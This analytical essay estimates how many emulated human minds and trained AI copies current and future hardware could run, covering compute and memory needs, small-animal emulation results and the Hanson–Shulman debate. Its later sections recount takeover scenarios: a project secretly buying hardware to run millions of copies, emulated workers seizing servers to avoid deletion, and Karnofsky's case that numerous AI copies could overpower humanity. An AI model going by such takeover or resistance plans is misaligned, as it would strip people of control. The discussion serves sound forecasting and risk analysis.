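| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes | Year on the supercomputer trend | Year on the ordinary-computer trend |
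|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neurons and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll, most participants in the Oxford workshop placed the necessary level of detail between spiking networks and metabolism. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that exact numbers aren't necessary, because a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years to the forecast. That is reasonable for forecasting a date, but estimating a population requires more precise numbers, because a given set of computers could run ten million times as many minds at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each as at 10²⁵.

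The spiking row also seems to contain an error. Its inputs are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the row gives 10¹⁸. Using 10¹⁹ would delay the two dates by about four and six years.

### What a million dollars buys

On the supercomputer trend, $1 million should have bought 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) lists actual prices from a year later. Nvidia's V100 chip performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, so $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the projection. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost around $1 billion, so $1 million bought about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 1/2,500 of the projection.

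Much of the error in the supercomputer column comes from its starting point. For 2008, the roadmap cites Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that had just passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but cost about $100 million. The other column's estimates were too low, at least for AI chips. It predicts that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2023, but $1 million of V100s already provided ten times that in 2020.

If computing per dollar had grown since 2020 at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, $1 million would buy about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2026, a tenth of the projection for 2019. This figure overstates the computing available to an emulation, because the speeds quoted for AI chips are for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, and a simulated brain, with its sparse, irregular connections, can't use the circuits that do this. An H100 chip reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on dense tables but only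 6.7 × 10¹³ on ordinary arithmetic.

Memory fell short too. The roadmap expected $1 million to buy the 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network by 2019. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the typical price of such machines at $600 million. (This is the most expensive kind of memory, and the price includes everything else in the machine.)

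An emulation also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a detailed simulated body and several times that for an environment that convinces all the senses. Together, these are less than a thousandth of the computing for a mind that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If a mind needs only 10¹⁵, they could take half as much computing as the mind or more, so the virtual comforts in Hanson's scenario are relatively cheap only if minds need much more than that. Copies could share an environment, though, and Sandberg and Bostrom think a much cruder one would be enough for an emulation to function.

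### Doing the brain's work and emulating the brain

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He thought there was a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stressed that he isn't a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists don't agree on an answer.

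He gave most weight to estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms just well enough to match its performance. Most of these fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. For example, suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives one spike a second, and handling a spike takes 10 operations. The total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The roadmap's spiking network takes so much more because it has ten times as many synapses and updates all of them a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened.

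Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, but trusted this method less because nobody knows how typical those parts are. A third method uses the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit, under which a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The roadmap's electrophysiology level needs 10²² operations a second, and each operation erases many bits on an ordinary computer. An emulation at that level would therefore do far more irreversible computing than the brain could. Most of the extra arithmetic would go into reproducing the physics of cell membranes, much as simulating the currents in a pocket calculator takes far more arithmetic than the calculator does.

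This is why matching what a brain does is a different target from emulating it. A program can draft contracts as well as Maria without going through the same internal steps as her brain, but an emulation of her must go through those steps. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

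Anyone who uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for emulated workers is also assuming the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and enough memory to keep the processors busy. Emulation was originally attractive because nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks. Copying the brain part by part keeps that advantage but requires enough computing power to simulate every part.

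Engineers might eventually train a smaller network to imitate a finished emulation. The network could predict the next few seconds of someone's behavior fairly well. Capturing how a person's beliefs and habits change over years seems harder, since the training data might have to come from running the full emulation for years. How much computing this would save is unknown.

### What emulations of worms, flies and mice can do

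Experiments on small animals are the best evidence about how much detail an emulation needs, and so far they point in two directions.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a wiring diagram of them in 1986, but no faithful emulation exists yet. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail. Its virtual worm wriggles toward a chemical in a realistic zigzag, but the model can't reproduce most of the worm's other behavior. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity about 20 steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. Predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

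The worm also shows why a wiring diagram may not be enough. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse. If human brains depend on such signals as heavily, an emulation at the spiking level would leave out something important. However, worms seem to rely on these signals unusually heavily, and many of their neurons don't spike at all.

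Research on flies is more encouraging for simple models. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a spiking network from the wiring of more than 127,000 fly neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple rule and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model's predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental results. This agreement is impressive for so crude a model, but both behaviors depend on fairly short, well-studied circuits, and the model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them.

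In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the virtual fly with 91 percent "behavior accuracy", but that figure seems to come from Shiu's 164 predictions, not from comparing the virtual fly's movements with a real fly's. Shiu, a coauthor of the 2025 report, owns equity in Eon. The virtual fly can't form memories because its synapses never change.

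Hobbyists have connected a map of the male fly's nervous system to video games. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

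Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A detailed model from the Swiss Blue Brain Project has 4.2 million rat neurons, but the project used software to guess the connections from the shapes of the cells. Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, but they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this will remain infeasible in mammals for the foreseeable future. Without such recordings, researchers would have to work out how each human neuron behaves from structure alone.

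Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by the same report's estimate. The fly results are a reason to take the spiking level seriously, but they provide very little evidence about learning. A copied lawyer would need to remember the beginning of a meeting to be useful, so the relevant computing figure for the labor market has to include changing synapses.

### Arithmetic, memory and links between chips

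Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for two kinds of emulation. The simpler one uses basic spiking neurons. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither can form lasting memories, and both leave out the chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond. The researchers warn that a realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

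On these assumptions, a single modern AI chip can run a worm or fly brain. A mouse brain would need a small cluster of chips, and a human brain would need a very large one. In 2024 a group used 14,000 chips to simulate a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran at about 1/120 of real time and did not reproduce any particular person's wiring.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a human emulation would be within reach of the largest AI clusters, such as xAI's Colossus with its 100,000 H100s. Their comparison uses the chips' speed on dense matrix calculations, which totals 10²⁰ FLOP/s. On ordinary arithmetic, Colossus reaches about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly half of what the more detailed emulation needs if the computer updates every synapse at every step.

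Memory is the bigger obstacle. A mouse brain needs one to two terabytes, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has 0.288, so the model has to be spread over four to seven chips even if one chip could do the arithmetic. Those chips then have to exchange signals constantly. Over the past two decades, the peak speed of hardware has tripled every two years, but the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, and the speed of the links between chips only 1.4-fold. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

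Computers can avoid much of this work through event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives instead of thousands of times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. Some chips are designed for it, including those in Hala Point, a system Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories. Hala Point holds 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain would take 75 such systems for the neurons and about 1,300 for the synapses.

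### A count for 2026

A rough count published online in 2026 uses these requirements to estimate how many emulated minds could run. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the count's technical appendices, and some of the arithmetic needs correcting.

The count starts from the more detailed emulation in the 2025 report and takes a human brain to have 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Each neuron costs about 3.45 million FLOP/s, or 3 × 10¹⁷ in total. A synapse takes 8 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second:

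*170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s*

Synapses therefore account for 98 percent of the arithmetic, and the whole emulation would need about 209,000 H100s working on nothing else.

Memory traffic would be a much tighter limit. Each synapse takes 16 bytes, so reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so one emulation would need 9 million H100s. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about four minds.

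Event-driven simulation solves most of this problem. Neurons in the cortex fire perhaps one to five times a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates only make the last signal fade a little more. A formula can calculate the total fading when the next spike arrives. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so at one spike a second each synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which limits the saving for the whole brain to about 44-fold. Allowing for the difficulty of delivering spikes between chips, the count uses a range of 10-fold to 50-fold.

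To form lasting memories, the emulation must also store data on how each synapse is changing, which doubles the storage per synapse to 32 bytes and roughly doubles the arithmetic. Storing some of the numbers less precisely then brings the total down to between 3 and 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). One mind would therefore need close to the entire memory of El Capitan.

After these savings, holding the synapses takes more chips than doing the arithmetic. The count puts the need at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, with 20,000 as the central figure. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the computing power of one H100. For the world's supply, the count uses figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that appeared in 2025:

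| End of year | AI chips in the world, in H100-equivalents | Emulations at 20,000 each | Emulations on 1 percent of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, while the median American lawyer earns $72.67 an hour. At these costs, the market limit is zero for practically every trade, because a copy would cost more to run than it could earn.

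If the cost halved every 1.7 years, as it has recently for AI computing, it would reach $200 an hour in about 13 years and $2 an hour in about 25. It would probably take longer, because memory is the expensive part of an emulation.

### Whether 20,000 chips are enough

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so three petabytes would fill 37,500 H100s and five petabytes would fill 62,500. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 therefore looks too low.

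The count's high figure of 40,000 chips, rounded down from about 44,000, assumes 3.5 petabytes of data. To reach the central figure, engineers would have to shrink the data to 2 petabytes by deleting a large share of the weakest synapses. The low figure would require shrinking it to 1 petabyte. The idea is plausible because synapses vary enormously in strength and the weakest may contribute little, but no one has tested it on a detailed brain simulation. An employer who wants a particular lawyer would also want to know that the deletions hadn't removed her knowledge of case law.

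Newer chips reduce the number of H100-equivalents needed, but by less than their extra memory suggests. A Blackwell Ultra has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fit on 10,000 to 17,000 of them. But each also has roughly two and a half times the computing power, so the emulation takes about 26,000 to 43,000 H100-equivalents. The upper half of the count's range is therefore reasonable with new hardware and no deleted synapses, while the lower half depends on deleting some.

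Less precise numbers let a chip work twice as fast, and the appendix seems to count this saving twice in its estimate of the arithmetic, once by halving the operations and again by doubling the chip's speed. If the saving is counted once, the arithmetic needs about 9,000 chips instead of 5,000. The mistake doesn't matter much, because the memory needs more chips than that.

It does matter for speed. In the count, emulations could run at up to about five times human speed, because at that speed each chip would have 20 millionths of a second for each step and would need 11 millionths to update its share of the neurons. But this estimate leaves out most of the work on synapses. If the arithmetic fully occupies 9,000 of the 20,000 chips at human speed, all 20,000 together could run the emulation at only about twice human speed. Reading scattered data from memory is also inefficient, and by the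 count's figures this alone could occupy 12,000 to 36,000 chips at human speed if no synapses were deleted.

These speeds are all far below that of Hanson's typical em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a step would last a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels 30 meters. If every chip has to wait for the others at each step, as the count assumes, a mind spread over a data center couldn't run that fast. On present hardware, Hanson's rule that twice the speed takes twice the hardware fails well before 100 times human speed, though it may hold for compact computers of the future.

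Short-lived copies could save memory by sharing it, which the count leaves out. A hundred one-hour spurs from the same lawyer would start with identical synapses, so they could share one stored brain and each store only its own changes. The saving would be modest, however, because each spur would still need about 9,000 chips for its arithmetic.

### From two thousand minds to a trillion

The assumptions about one mind have an enormous effect on the number that would fit on the 40 million H100-equivalents of late 2026:

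| Requirement for one mind | H100-equivalents per mind | Minds on the 2026 stock | Growth in the stock needed for a trillion minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the chips' top speed, ignoring memory | 1 | 40 million | 25,000-fold |
| The 2026 count, with many synapses deleted | 20,000 | 2,000 | 500 million-fold |
| Five petabytes on H100s, with no deletion | 62,500 | 640 | 1.6 billion-fold |
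| The roadmap's electrophysiology level, 10²² FLOP/s | 150 million | one, at about a quarter of human speed | 3.7 trillion-fold |

The first row is closest to Hanson's assumption, but it leaves out the memory he also called for. His 10¹⁵ bits come to 125 terabytes, which would fill about 1,600 H100s. On his figures, the 2026 stock would therefore hold about 26,000 minds, not 40 million.

The 2026 estimate of 2,000 minds is a better guide to emulation than the 40 million because it is based on a description of a brain, but it could easily be ten times too high or too low. The number would fall if an emulation had to include chemical signals outside the synapses or hundreds of compartments per neuron. Engineers with a working emulation to experiment on would presumably find ways to simplify it, which would raise the number.

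A trillion minds at 20,000 chips each would need 500 million times the 2026 stock. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the stock would reach the required size in about 21 years. The power supply would fall short much sooner. An H100 uses about a kilowatt with its cooling, so each mind would draw 20 megawatts, and a trillion of them would use more than 150 times as much power as all the sunlight Earth absorbs.

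Running a trillion human-speed minds on the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity uses today would leave 20 watts for each mind, the same as a brain uses. Hardware and software would together have to become about a million times more efficient. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough for a mind and memory were not a constraint, each mind would draw about a kilowatt, and efficiency would have to improve only fiftyfold.

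## How many copies could run on the day the first emulation works

Emulating a brain requires enough computing power, a scan, and models of how brain cells behave, and one of these will be ready last. If it is the computing power, the makers of the first emulation will need every machine they can afford just to run it. They can add a second copy only when they get more hardware or find a way to use less of it. If the scan or the cell models come last, computers will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, and the makers can start many copies at once. Computing power that already exists when the first human-level digital mind works, beyond what one mind needs, is usually called a hardware overhang.

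Hanson's population figures describe a period later than the day the first emulation works. His talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) skips the transition and starts "once things have settled down a bit".

### A ten-year wait for the brain model

Suppose a project can spend $1 billion on computers, exactly enough in year 0 to buy the hardware for one mind at human speed, and that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. (All these figures are invented.) The last column shows the price spread over three years of continuous use, excluding electricity.

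| Year | Hardware for one mind | Minds for $1 billion | Hardware cost per mind per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | $38,000 |
| 5 | $100 million | 10 | $3,800 |
| 10 | $10 million | 100 | $380 |
| 15 | $1 million | 1,000 | $38 |
| 20 | $100,000 | 10,000 | $3.80 |

If the brain model is ready by year 0, a budget of $1 billion pays for one copy at the start, ten in year 5 and 100 in year 10. If the model isn't ready until year 10, the same budget pays for 100 copies on the first day. The overhang doesn't increase the number of copies at a given date, but it means that everyone else loses the ten years in which they could have watched the number grow.

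A hundred copies at $380 an hour wouldn't transform the labor market either, since the median American lawyer earns about $73 an hour. In this example, the brain model has to come about 15 years late before large numbers of copies could pay for themselves on the first day. If the price halved every 1.7 years, as it recently has for AI chips, a ten-year wait would give the project nearly 60 copies instead of 100.

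The number of copies can also grow without new hardware. In his 2008 post, Hanson expected the first emulation to be needlessly detailed, and thought engineers could easily reduce its computation by several orders of magnitude by simplifying it. A thousandfold reduction would let the same machines run a thousand copies instead of one, even if computing had been the last technology to arrive. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could achieve such a large reduction without understanding how the emulation worked. Event-driven simulation is some evidence for Hanson, because it might reduce computation 10-fold to 50-fold and needs no theory of thought. But the estimate of 20,000 chips per mind already includes that reduction, and nobody knows how much further the computation can be reduced.

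### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) applied similar reasoning to AI in general. They were responding to a common argument that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060, because computers as powerful as a brain would be cheap within a few decades and programmers would need perhaps twenty more years to write the software.

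Sandberg summarized their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. That suggests good software is the harder part. If hardware is the obstacle instead, human-level AI should arrive as soon as the largest machines can run it. It would arrive early, with little computing to spare, and could then grow only about as fast as the hardware. If software is the obstacle, it should arrive later, with a large overhang of spare computing and a sudden jump. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a late but smooth arrival.

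He added that brain emulation could get stuck on neuroscience in the same way. Among other things, he suggested speeding up scanning and neuroscience so that emulations would arrive while computing was still scarce.

If the hardware for one mind becomes affordable years before the first emulation works, and prices keep falling, the same money will run several copies on the first day. This depends on the emulation arriving late relative to the hardware it needs, and nobody knows how much hardware that is. If an emulation has to track the chemistry inside every cell, the first one could arrive in 2100 and still need the largest computer in the world, so the transition would be smooth despite the late date.

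### Sandberg's simulation of the three technologies

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate the probability of each order in which the required technologies could be ready. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly picks random values for the uncertain quantities and records how the results vary. For each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg drew a level of detail for the emulation, usually near the roadmap's electrophysiology level, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing prices that eventually levels off. In the model, serious scanning research starts within 30 years and takes about a decade, while the time needed for the neuroscience varies much more. The first emulation works when the slowest of the technologies is ready.

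Computing came last in 56 percent of the runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became good enough. Among the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080.

Sandberg measured spare computing by how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one works. He chose that sum because he thought an emulation at about that price could begin to compete with human workers, which fits the $38 an hour in the table. When computing is the last requirement to be met, the number is always between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the project's whole budget of $1 million to $1 billion is only just enough for one. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number varies widely. It is below 1,000 in the densest part of the results, but the upper quarter reaches several billion and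 the top tenth reaches 10¹⁶. The largest numbers come from runs in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg wasn't sure how plausible those runs are.

These odds depend heavily on the price data. With an older data set, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of the runs and computing in only 32 percent. When Sandberg replaced the levelling-off curves with a steady exponential trend, the median date moved to 2115 and computing generally came last, leaving little spare computing capacity. This late but smooth arrival had seemed hard to defend in 2010. Even in the main version, runs with an overhang tend to come earlier than runs without one. The date of arrival is therefore a poor guide to how sudden it will be.

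The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing is last, researchers should be able to emulate small animals first, and people could then see them waiting for a computer powerful enough to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come after decades in which the field seemed to make no progress. If scanning is last, a few scanned brains might become the templates for a very large number of copies.

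Sandberg said his predictions should be taken "with a great deal of salt" because the inputs were largely his own guesses, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. But the model does show how wide the range is. Under the same assumptions, the first day could have a single copy that costs a billion dollars or billions of copies for a million dollars.

### The order as it looks in 2026

The roundworm is the clearest case so far of cell models lagging far behind scanning and computing power. Its wiring diagram is 40 years old and one chip could run an emulation of its brain, but the cell models are still missing.

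The same may happen with human brains. By the 2026 count, the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus could already run about five minds, but the largest detailed map of human brain tissue still covers only about a cubic millimetre. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool that proofreads about 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take 20 months, and a human brain, which is more than a million times larger, would take about two million years. Even with many people and machines sharing the work and the tools improving quickly, a map of a whole human brain is still a long way off.

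If the detail assumed in the 2026 count is enough, the overhang has already begun to build. The count's running cost of $40,000 an hour nearly matches the table's figure for year 0. AI companies also build clusters several times larger than Sandberg's maximum budget would buy, which makes computing less likely to come last than his 56 percent estimate suggests. But if an emulation has to track metabolism, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, one mind would need about 250 times the world's 2026 stock of AI chips running at top speed, or nearly 4,000 times that stock using ordinary arithmetic. Computing could then easily come last. The Oxford workshop's range, from spiking networks to metabolism, allows for both possibilities.

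### Who would get the spare computers

Even if we knew the order, an overhang would only mean that enough computers exist. Other people own and use them. How many copies run on the first day depends on how much of that hardware the first project can get. This was one of the main points in the 2008 exchange between Hanson, Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and comments.

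In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson thought the exclusive right to make an emulation that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, but he doubted that anyone could raise a trillion for a project with a 1 percent chance of success. Once a 1 percent chance cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. (If each project had an independent 1 percent chance, it would take 69 of them to give even odds of at least one success.) Hanson didn't see how the winner could be much more than a year ahead of its closest rival. The winner would use that time to make its emulation cheaper, and would start selling copies when they cost well below the wages of some profession. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept them.

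Miller pointed out in *Billion Dollar Bots* that the first project could rent computers instead of buying them. If 1,000 hours were enough to prove that it had made an emulation, a group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for that long. He guessed that the first emulation would still be slow, perhaps taking ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

Renting would bring the first emulation forward by five years at the rate in the table, but the group would have no money or computers left after the 1,000 hours. If it bought hardware instead, it would own only a tenth as much as it could rent. An emulation that someone can barely afford to rent for six weeks doesn't start a population. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, Miller's $300 million would rent about 128,000 H100s for 1,000 hours, enough for six minds by the 2026 count.

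Shulman thought the winning project could get far more. In his comments, he imagined it buying much of the existing hardware in several countries and running millions of copies on it, all starting with the same aims. His post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* suggests ways to get the machines without a government's server farms. A private firm could have fast emulations write books, games and music, sell the works anonymously online, and rent computers with the proceeds. Or it could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with spare computing power.

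These methods work only if each mind is cheap to run. Renting a tenth of the world's AI chips in late 2026 would cost about $82 billion a year at the March price, and those chips would run about 200 minds. Renting that many would also raise the price. Millions of copies could run on the first day only if the brain model arrived long after the hardware, or if a mind needed much less computing than assumed in the 2026 count.

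### What the first copies could do with a lead

Shulman's larger claim was that the first copies would quickly make it possible to run more. In his model, a project with *h* units of hardware can run *e* researchers per unit, or *h* × *e* in total. Their work adds to *s*, the total research done so far on making emulations efficient. As *s* grows, *e* rises, so the workforce grows even if *h* doesn't.

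To see how much the starting number of copies matters, suppose the project has already put in 10,000 researcher-years and *e* rises with the square root of *s* (both assumptions are invented). Starting with 1,000 copies, the project makes its emulations 5 percent more efficient in the first year. Starting with a million, it doubles their efficiency in about a week and makes them about 50 times as efficient by the end of the year. If *e* instead rises in proportion to *s*, a million copies double it every two and a half days. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar argument about trained AI, that better software could keep accelerating progress even with fixed hardware.

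This arithmetic treats a million researchers working for a day as equal to one researcher working for 2,700 years. Sandberg himself explained slow progress in software by saying that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten, since each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. The same would be true of copies. Faster copies could shorten the thinking but not every experiment, and the 2026 hardware could run a mind at only about twice human speed. An overhang would probably lead to a burst of easy improvements, then slower progress than the equation implies.

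Hanson objected that a copy doing research could have earned wages elsewhere, so using it costs the owner those wages, however little it costs to run. If copies rent for $100 an hour and cost $20 to run, the owner gives up $100 for each hour of research, which is what a rival would pay to hire one. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Both points are right once copies are on the market, but until then no rival can hire a million experts in emulation at any price, because they don't exist. Shulman's argument therefore depends on how long the first project can keep its method secret.

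Hanson expected leaks. He thought humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy human innovations, whereas farmers and industrialists could copy one another and had much smaller leads. Shulman answered that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer, and that no government that understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. Even a lead of about a year, Hanson's own estimate, might be long enough. With a million copies at the start, a year's lead gives a 50-fold gain even under the weaker assumption, but with 1,000 it gives almost none.

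Someone who stole the emulation method, or an emulated mind, could run copies on other machines. A leak therefore might not reduce the number of copies, since the spare computing capacity would still be used, but the copies would have more owners. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favored developing emulation in the open, as long as people can secure the computers that run the emulations. If they can't, openness might be more dangerous.

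### Copies that accept deletion

Hanson also doubted that copies would stay united, and Shulman's 2010 paper is partly a response. It describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Members would therefore agree to the regular resets he had proposed in 2008, even though each reset deletes them.

Such a group would get more work out of the same hardware. It could start every short task with a well-rested copy, as in Alexander's surgeon example, and Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold. It could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best one as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Copies who cared mainly about their own survival would resist this, and in a competitive market the superorganisms would outbid them for computers.

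Shulman thought the same loyalty would matter in politics and war. Suppose each of two powers could destroy the other but would lose 90 percent of its own population in doing so. A superorganism would see those losses as routine deletion and replacement rather than the disaster ordinary individuals would see. But two superorganisms could enforce a treaty by sending joint inspection teams and regularly resetting them, so that inspectors couldn't take home military secrets.

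It is uncertain whether people would agree to this. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. As he notes, that question is about a person's future self. A member of a superorganism has to accept instead that a sibling copy will carry on in her place. However, a project needs only a few suitable volunteers, and soldiers already risk death for people much less like them than a copy would be.

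In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman had described what might happen if the copies were less willing. In his example, millions of programmers copied from a woman named Alice work in one server farm. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of Bob, who has learned it, will do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay their rent and all face deletion at once. If they resist, they may seize the hardware from its owners. Shulman argued that if the owners can make them accept deletion, the same control would let one project use its copies to take over the world.

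Hanson replied in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted a great deal of death and inequality, mostly without totalitarian rule. He also suggested that, as a precaution, owners could introduce better workers gradually, keep copies that will become obsolete together on separate hardware, train each family for several jobs, or promise retirement at a very slow speed. Other copies of Alice could even own the machines and make the decision.

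Most of these precautions need time and variety, which a large overhang would not provide. In the first weeks, there might be a million copies of three or four people, all equally new, with the same few skills and perhaps in the same handful of data centers. If the population had grown from one copy over ten years, there would have been time to spread the copies out.

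## Counting trained AI models with the same method

Trained models, which learn their abilities from data, came into use for work while researchers were still struggling to emulate the brains of worms and flies. Like an emulation, a trained model is a file that runs on any suitable computer, so several writers have applied the emulation arithmetic to it. Some of that arithmetic suits models better than brains, but the rest is hard to apply, mostly because it's unclear what counts as one model worker.

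### What carries over from emulations

Copying costs almost nothing for both emulated humans and trained models. An emulated human would take up petabytes, while a large model fits in the memory of one or two servers, and the developer can load copies onto all its servers. The same basic division also works for trained models. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, tries it with five methods, one of them based on the brain.

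Hanson expected copies of about a thousand people to do most of the work in an em economy. Trained models are even more concentrated. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Any of them can draft contracts and write code, so the economy doesn't need separate originals for law and programming.

Training AI models also creates a hardware overhang. Training consists largely of running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting it, so the developer's data center can then run copies of the finished model, whereas the microscopes left over from scanning a brain can't run emulations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects the clusters of about 2027 to be able to run millions of instances of the model they trained, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Weighted by speed, one million instances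 would count as 10 million to 100 million people.

### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy had already put a number on this in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wanted to show that AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity, because AIs of ordinary human ability could do it by weight of numbers. He supposed that someone trains the first such system around 2036, and that it can do anything a person working remotely can do. The calculation fits on one line:

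*10³⁰ FLOP to train ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years*

The computing used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Strictly, the 300 million is a number of copy-years. If training took three months, the same machines could run 1.2 billion copies at once and would finish the 300 million years of work in another three months.

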